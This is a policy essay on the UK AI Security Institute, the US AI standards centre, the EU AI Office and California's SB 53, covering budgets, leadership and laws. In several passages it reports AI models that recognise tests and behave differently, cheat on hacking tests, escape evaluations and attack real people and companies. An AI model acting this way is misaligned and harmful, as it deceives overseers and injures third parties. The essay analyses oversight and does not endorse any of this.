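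AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. Its makers also followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to companies.

| Range | Simulated target | Results |
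|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version completed 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | The newer Mythos version completed 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Well-defended company | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt; GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

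Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote in a post, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had turned off their safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The error may have shortened the range's useful life, but AISI will still need a harder test for the next models.

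Building Zero Energy was worthwhile. It revealed a large jump in ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that might not have shown up on an easier range. Strong models now always succeed on it, but AISI can still compare how long they take and what they cost. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429, against 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Old ranges can also show when weaker models, including those that anyone can download, reach a level that only the best models used to reach.

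Some tests of AI models stop being useful sooner than others. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on its simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests can't measure any further improvement. But the two models scored 52% and 51% on tasks that involved avoiding detection, so these will remain useful for months or years, depending on how fast models improve.

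The forgetting model can illustrate how much capacity this ageing could remove. If a generation of AI models lasts six months and 0.7 of an institute's capacity carries over to the next, the highest share Benkard expected to carry over between different aircraft, the institute loses about 6% a month, spread evenly. If it also loses 4% a month to ordinary forgetting and adds one unit a month, its capacity levels off at about 10 units, compared with 25 under forgetting alone. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that an institute could lose more capacity to obsolescence than to forgetting.

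### When models suspect a test

Some tests lose value because models recognise them. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, an overseer can learn little from that behaviour about whether the model is safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour in 96% of cases.

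Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 scenarios of such a test. If every scenario counts as evidence, the tester can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 0.6% of the time. But if the tester counts only the 4% of scenarios in which the model didn't suspect a test, 20 remain, and the true rate could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level. The 14% figure is the worst case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, or may behave the same way regardless.

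Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the company's audit records for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether these choices made the model look safer than it was, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the old scores for test awareness.

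An older test can still expose a dangerous model, although a pass is less reassuring than it used to be. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a test in which Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside the exercise. When they recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers not to excuse bad behaviour just because the model thought nothing was real.

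Recognising tests is part of a wider problem. Overseers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

### What AISI reused and what it rebuilt

AISI's clearest example of reusable capacity is Inspect, software that gives a model a task, records what it does and scores the result. AISI released it in spring 2024, when many of its tests were still lists of questions for chatbots. Like the Oxford scientists, who reused their carrier with new contents, AISI kept Inspect and has since added tools for running agents in isolated environments, testing their hacking skills and analysing the records they leave.

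*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that governments, companies and academics around the world now use AISI's tools. Adam Beaumont was AISI's director at the time and had an interest in praising them, but outsiders had little reason to adopt software they did not find useful. Wide use does not show that AISI now builds each new test faster than an institute without its experience would. Inspect also gives AISI only a small lead over latecomers, because they can use it for free.

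Access to models has carried over as well. AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. AISI's relationship with the US centre also survived a change of US president and a new name for the centre. The two bodies agreed to work together in April 2024, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year, and published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. These relationships remain useful when a new model appears, but a developer can still refuse access to it.

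Staff skill is harder to observe, but some of what AISI's researchers learned applies to any model and will change how testers who know it design the next test. They found that a model's measured ability depends on how much computing power the tester lets it use, and that models had cheated in all of AISI's tests of hacking ability.

The researchers also predicted some of their own difficulties. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found much of this happening in new models. AISI was judging its own forecast, but it had published the forecast before checking it, and its staff used it to decide what to measure.

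In 2026 AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs the agents used it to act against real people, which AISI had not foreseen. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it also restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. A setup that is safe for testing a weak agent may be dangerous with a strong one, so reusing old methods without checking them can do harm.

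AISI reported the incident in August and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. Several of its teams worked on the repairs with help from the NCSC, which had also reviewed the design of Zero Energy. AISI could rebuild within weeks because it already had engineers and a partner to call on. Its general capacity helped it replace the old tests faster, though it did not keep them useful. Zero Energy still took five months to build, and the first GPT-6 models beat it as soon as AISI tried them.

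## What have three years of government AI institutes built?

In November 2023, during the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, the British and American governments each announced an institute to test advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US centre had much the same task, and neither could regulate. Three years later, they differ widely in funding, leadership and standing. Both started at the same time, so an early start can't have been enough by itself to build lasting oversight capacity.

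### How the UK institute grew

In 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Security Institute. According to its progress reports, the institute hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and had a technical team of more than 30 by that May. The team has since grown to more than 100. By May 2026 the government had backed the institute with a total of £360 million, according to The Star.

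Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. If the average tour lasts two years, about 4% of the staff leave each month. If they took everything they knew with them, the monthly retention rate for knowledge would be about 0.96, the figure Benkard estimated for Lockheed. The real loss should be smaller, because software and written methods stay behind.

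*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that AISI tested 16 models in its first year. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30. According to Beaumont, AISI's work that year with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. In spring 2026, AISI's testers took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US centre. These lists are some outside confirmation of AISI's work. A company may want to show that it cooperates with governments, but it has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

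In February 2025 ministers changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and gave it a new team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, as SecurityInformed reported. The institute also continued research that the new name did not obviously cover. Later that year AISI published a study in *Science* on how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants, and in 2026 it studied why chatbots flatter their users.

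AISI has also had three directors. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left in August 2025 for a senior civil service post whose duties include the institute, according to *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. His successor, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and returned there a year later. Henry de Zoete, who replaced Beaumont, had helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). That is high turnover for three years, but both former directors moved to related government jobs, so their successors can still ask them for advice.

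Jade Leung has provided more continuity. She became chief technology officer in spring 2024 and the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025, splitting her time between Downing Street and the institute, as Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. AISI has also survived a change of governing party, a further change of prime minister and the abolition of its parent department.

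The AI Security Institute's access to companies still has limits. The institute says close collaboration gives it privileged access to how companies develop their models, but The Star reports that its researchers are not told how the leading models are trained. Both can be true, since a company can explain its safety procedures without revealing its training methods. The institute also keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can judge only part of its work.

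### What survived in Washington

The US centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The centre signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. That June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the centre and focused it more on national security and foreign models. NIST (2025) confirmed in a staff briefing that the centre would remain part of the institute.

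The agreements outlasted the change of administration. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the centre had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit its new instructions. Under these agreements the centre can test models before and after release, including in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with safeguards weakened or removed, so testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

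By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This total isn't directly comparable with AISI's, because AISI counts models, while the centre could count two tests of the same model as two evaluations. Still, 40 is a substantial number for such a small organisation. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a description of the new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer, but testing continued.

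A separate partnership with the company Scale AI took 20 months to produce its first test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Even when models identified a question as possibly dangerous, they usually answered it.

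The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied much of the skill in building tests. The partnership survived two changes of name and several changes of director, but Scale's staff must now hold some of the knowledge people gained from it. Scale says it could repeat the exercise in any field the government cares about. If the partnership ended, the centre would keep the test questions but might struggle to write new ones.

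Leadership has been much less stable than the agreements. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, ABC News found that the post still had no permanent holder.

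The centre kept some of its expertise. In July Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, was still its head of AI safety, and Transformer reported that many people considered its technical staff among the best in Washington. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI has also credited the centre with insights into two new vulnerabilities. The centre's absence from the two company reports in 2026 therefore does not prove that it has stopped finding problems. The bigger weakness was that nobody was required to act on its findings. The centre appears to have tested Mythos shortly before the government restricted it, but the results seem to have had little effect on that decision.

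The centre was renamed a second time in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Its mandate hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's main role in almost the same sentence as the 2025 briefing, with "SI" in place of "AI".

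### What the centre stopped publishing

In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. A few days earlier, Trump had ordered the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. He let the head of one of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who supported the NSA's involvement, wrote to two White House officials asking that the centre be allowed to publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that private researchers and companies build on its public findings.

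ABC News overstated the change when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre finished NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, 22 days after the Chinese model came out. NIST also lists a later assessment of GLM-5.3, guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide, open for comment until February 2027, to measuring how far AI helps people with dangerous tasks.

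NIST no longer publishes tests of named American models. Its joint assessment with AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which it doesn't name in that comparison. The shift had begun before the June order, since every model-specific assessment that NIST lists from after the 2025 renaming is of a Chinese model. AISI, by contrast, publishes results for named American models.

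American officials may still learn from the unpublished tests, but outside researchers can't check them for mistakes, and the public can't tell whether ministers have ignored a warning. The Office of Technology Assessment's reports remained useful after its staff had gone because anyone could read them.

### What the money would buy

Congress gave the US centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The $15 million figure that IFP and Transformer use includes half of that loan. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so without new money the centre is back to $10 million a year. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* gives the same figure for its initial budget.

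AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million at the exchange rate The Star used in May 2026. Set against that sum, the American figures look like this:

| Annual amount | What it represents | AISI's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress, fiscal 2026 | 8.8 |
| $15 million | The same, with half of the loan | 5.9 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a limited centre | 3.4 |
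| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 3.3 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | 1.0 |

IFP sorted the centre's duties under the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions into four groups. It estimated how many people each group would need by talking to leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in places such as AISI. It estimated that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200, close to the top of the ordinary federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover other costs.

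In the $84 million version, the four groups of tasks cost $52 million, which would pay for about 150 people at that price. Nearly half of the $52 million ($24.6 million) goes on developing tests and standards. Another $13.7 million is for running tests and monitoring AI, $10.2 million for sharing the findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million covers leaders and support staff, overheads (10%), outside contracts (another 10%) and computing (8%). The $26 million version would cover basic tests and minimum standards but leave out many secondary tasks.

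IFP has an incentive to estimate high because it wants Congress to spend more, but some of its assumptions may understate the costs. The 8% share for computing looks low, given how much test results depend on it. The plan to move engineers to other work after the first tests also looks optimistic, since AISI's engineers are still building new tests. But the centre could save money by using AISI's free software. The $84 million is best read as a rough indication of the scale required.

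Salaries explain little of the gap between the two bodies. AISI's salary limit of £145,000 is about $195,000, almost exactly what IFP assumed. Britain's larger budget mainly pays for more staff and more research. AISI also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion.

### Closer to the White House

In spring 2026 Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, its director of cybersecurity policy, to help manage the US centre. By October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November ABC News reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

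Supporters say this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official also blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. This argument is serious because the centre already had skilled staff and access to models but lacked influence. AISI's influence probably comes partly from Leung's position in Downing Street.

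Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal makes it reasonable to worry about political interference, although it suggests hostility towards one company rather than favour to the whole industry. A small organisation may also struggle if three senior people turn to the White House's daily business.

Leung's case differs because she kept her job at AISI and AISI continued to publish, so outsiders can compare what ministers say with what the tests found. Outsiders have no such check on an American adviser whose results stay secret. Closeness to the White House had not brought the centre a larger budget by early November. It may well give the centre influence while the current officials take an interest, but that influence could disappear when they leave.

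The centre does have supporters elsewhere. ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing, and Budd's letter praised its staff. Neither OpenAI nor Budd would lose as much if the centre were weakened as a drug company does when the FDA slows down, but their support shows that an AI institute can acquire defenders outside the government of the day.

### Hiring in a hurry, twice

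The US government also tried to build AI expertise across its other agencies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered them to recruit AI specialists quickly, and the White House counted more than 200 hires by July 2024. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Many of the specialists were on probation or fixed-term contracts, which left them especially exposed to the 2025 staff cuts. In March 2025 the government also closed 18F, a team of technologists who had built software for agencies for more than a decade.

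In December 2025 the same administration announced the Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms. The government was again paying to find, vet and train people, soon after letting go of others with the same skills. Some former staff may return, and the first hiring drive may have taught recruiters how to assess AI specialists. But most recruits will leave at about the time they have learned how their agency works.

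The US centre lasted better than the hiring drive through the same change of president. The hiring drive spread newcomers among agencies with other priorities, while the centre kept its specialists together, with agreements and tests that a new colleague could take over. That structure may not fully explain why the centre lasted better, because it was also small enough to escape much attention and its work on Chinese models suited the new administration.

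### What late starters can borrow

Australia opened its own institute in 2026, after Leung visited its government the year before. In May it agreed with AISI to share research findings and work together on evaluation methods. Germany and the UK issued a joint statement on AI safety and security on 30 June. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that many other countries wanted to learn from AISI after it tested Mythos.

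These countries can skip much of the early work. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI's first sets of tests took thousands of hours to build. In November 2024 AISI released dozens of them for anyone to use with its free Inspect software, and in June 2026 it released parts of the engineering system behind its tests. A new institute in Berlin could therefore run a respectable first test of a public model within weeks of hiring its engineers, and could learn from AISI's mistakes with agents' internet access.

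A country that starts late still has to build its own working relationships with developers. At least ten countries or regions had AI institutes by the end of 2024, but outside the United States only AISI received Mythos. Experience is unlikely to be the whole reason, since some of the other institutes were nearly as old. AISI's size and its links with British intelligence probably helped. Companies also have limited time for outside testers and may prefer those who have already found something useful. An early start therefore probably helps a country more with access than with methods.

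### How both bodies do on the four claims

Both institutes clearly built capacity. AISI can now find dangers that no part of the British government could have found in 2023. The US centre built capacity on a much smaller scale. Together they published a report on Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. The report was preliminary and used only a few tests, but they could not have produced it so quickly without staff and tests already in place.

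AISI's capacity has lasted so far, though no government has yet cut its budget or wanted it to be quiet. The US centre has faced a harder test. It kept its agreements, its methods and some of its experts through a change of president and two changes of name, but lost its standing and its freedom to publish. At least over three years, capacity that depends on signed agreements and shared software seems to last longer than capacity that depends on senior politicians' willingness to listen.

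Two cases can't show why the outcomes differ. Britain gave its institute more money and more political support at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. The countries also differ in that most leading developers are American, which gives Washington other ways to influence them. Some American testing now takes place inside the NSA, where outsiders can't see it. The US government as a whole may therefore have gained more capacity than the centre's history suggests. The two cases also can't show how often such institutes fail, since both still exist.

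There is less evidence of transfer for the US centre than for AISI. The centre uses the same statistical method to compare successive models, and it borrowed AISI's simulated company network to test Kimi K3. In both cases it reused existing methods on new models, but the danger was familiar. For chemistry, it needed a new partner and 20 months to build DualChem, although that may have been hard for anyone to build.

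Neither body has shown that its capacity compounds. AISI tested 16 models in its first year and at least 15 in the following 13 months, while its technical staff grew to more than 100. By that count, it tested fewer models per researcher. But the count understates AISI's productivity, because testing an agent on a simulated network takes far more work than sending questions to a chatbot, and many of its staff do other research. A better measure would compare the hours an experienced team and a new team need to build similar tests. The new institutes could supply the new-team figures if they recorded their hours from the start.

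## Should expertise or legal power come first?

Britain and the United States built expertise first and left legal power for later, so neither the UK institute nor the US centre can force a company to hand over a model or fix a fault. The European Union passed a law and then hired people to enforce it, while California required companies to report on their own safety and left enforcement to its Attorney General. Both laws had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI escaped from an evaluation and hacked another company.

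### The EU set a date before it had the staff

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. The EU's AI Act requires developers of these models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Some models may pose "systemic risks", which include large cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

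The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Commission's AI Office gained on that date. The Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

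The EU later delayed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products will apply from August 2028. The powers over general-purpose models kept their original date (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

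Hiring fell further behind than the law did. The Commission planned to open the AI Office in June 2024 with more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). More than a year later, it had just over 125 (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). It had passed 140 by the time Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answered a parliamentary question about Claude Mythos in 2026 (reported in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office therefore took nearly two years to reach the staffing it had planned to open with. Just over 40 of its staff worked in the AI safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models.

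That unit and the one responsible for compliance together had 71 people when the new powers began. Politis reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in the two units during 2027. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the units needed at least 200 people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Both want strict enforcement, and their estimates may be too high, but even the Commission's plan to add posts implies that it started with too few people.

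Transformer found several reasons for the slow hiring. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed but far below what AI companies pay. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the European Commission did not announce an appointment until the summer of 2026, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

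At least two AI Office staff left for London in 2025, even though the Office had a much stronger legal mandate than the UK institute. Experts evidently don't choose an employer for its powers alone. But the law gave the Commission a reason to keep recruiting. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that in November 2025 the Commission planned to hire another 53 people because it was taking over more of the Act's enforcement.

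### Four months of enforcement

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, less than two weeks before the EU's new enforcement powers began. They used a previously unknown software flaw to get from their test environment to the internet and then broke into the platform (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from a company's blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

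The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they went to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models may pose systemic risks. In September a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

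In October Virkkunen announced that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

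By early December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine. Bloomberg reported that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January, but the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This pace is normal for the Commission. Christoph notes that when the EU's rules for large online platforms took effect in 2023, the Commission opened its first case within months but fined nobody in the first year.

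The AI Act's limited scope may matter more than the pace. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both companies' models escaped during tests. The Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far. The power to demand information helps only if the law covers the activity that caused the harm.

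If the Commission does proceed, its staff will have to judge whether the companies' new precautions are good enough. Under the Act, a developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A team that understands how agents escape could tell a useful commitment from a vague one, whereas a weaker team might accept procedures that would not have stopped the attack. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

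### California's reports and its lawsuit

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires much less of the government. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

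Other information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. Developers must send it regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year. SB 53 does not require the office to employ anyone who can test a model. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

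On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

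The state based its suit on its unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision from 1872, both of which long predate AI agents. The complaint's title page doesn't mention SB 53, but unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so a breach of SB 53 could still become part of the case.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of the 80 episodes. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also qualify if it causes catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

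The state learned about them by investigating, and even then it got little detail. Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with published information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI may dispute this. Still, a subpoena is most useful to an office that knows which records an AI developer keeps, and California has no equivalent of the UK institute to advise it.

### Would a statute protect the US centre?

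The US centre has the opposite problem, since it has experts but no law behind it. Its duties come from executive instructions, which a president or a commerce secretary can change. Two proposals in Congress would write those duties into law.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would give the centre's existing work a legal basis and require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Transformer reports that some members wanted to authorise far more money, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million.

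The second proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), is a discussion draft that goes further. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, according to Transformer. The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to set the centre up and another three months to appoint a director. Among other duties, the centre would test both American and foreign systems. It would also license and oversee independent auditors, whom developers of the most advanced models would have to hire. The developers would not have to follow the auditors' advice.

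The draft defines a model as acceptably safe if it has enough protection for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. To apply that test, these auditors would have to estimate how likely a disaster is and how much good the model will do, and nobody has a reliable method for either. Congress can't create people able to make this judgement by requiring it in law.

The draft would also replace state laws on the development of AI models with federal ones. Most Democrats thought this part too broad, which left the draft little chance of passing in the current Congress. Voters then gave Democrats control of both chambers in November. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

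In the meantime, the White House has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. The Accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering making it binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). It came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, far sooner than a statute could have. But a signatory can ignore the Accord without breaking any law, and it doesn't give the government any more experts of its own.

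A statute would protect the US centre from some of what happened to it in 2025 and 2026. An administration could not abolish the centre or rewrite its duties without Congress. Legally required work would probably continue, as the outlook reports did when the Economic Research Service lost its staff. So if Congress wants the centre to publish its assessments of American models, it should explicitly require this by law.

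The centre's funding would remain uncertain. When Congress authorises $100 million, it permits that spending but does not provide the money, and a separate vote each year decides how much the centre gets. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, still exists in law but has no budget. The draft also sets a deadline for appointing a director, but the deadline runs from the centre's creation, so it would not cover a vacancy three years later.

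Both bills would also leave officials free to ignore the centre's findings. Adding to the centre's duties would not have given its tests more influence when the government restricted Mythos. A law could instead require the Commerce Secretary to publish a response to the centre's findings before restricting a model. The Secretary could still disagree with the experts, but would have to explain why.

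### Specific rules and general powers

People who want expertise first argue that legislators who don't understand a technology will write poor rules. The July attack supports them to some extent, because the newest laws covered it less clearly than the oldest one did:

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Does it cover the July attack? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks from general-purpose models, with a general exemption for testing before release | Disputed |
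| SB 53's incident reports | Loss of control that causes death or injury, and a few other cases | Probably not |
| California's older laws | Deceptive business practices and public nuisances | The state argues that they do |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Any loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident | Yes, by its definition |

The European and Californian legislators seem to have expected that most dangers would arise after a model's release or cause visible harm. Better advice might have helped, but AI experts at the time could have made the same mistake. The UK institute did not foresee that its own test agents would attack real people. The broad wording of the older laws proved more useful, much as South Korea's general procedure for approving tests helped against a disease nobody had predicted.

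Broad laws also have drawbacks. A public nuisance case begins after the harm is done and may take years. The 1872 provision doesn't specify how secure a developer's test environment has to be, so a careful company can't be sure it is complying. Detailed rules are better at preventing harm when legislators know what to prevent.

Whether expertise should come first depends on the kind of legal power. Officials need to understand a danger before they set a technical standard for it, and the standard can become outdated as quickly as a test. They need much less foresight to demand documents, incident reports and access to models, and what they receive helps them learn what the rules should be. Legislators can safely grant this second power before the experts are in place, provided that it covers what companies do before they release a model.

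Waiting for expertise before starting on the law would also take too long. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. The UK institute was testing models within months of its founding. The law took longer in these two cases, which is a good argument for starting on it early, even though the experts will be more useful in the first few years.

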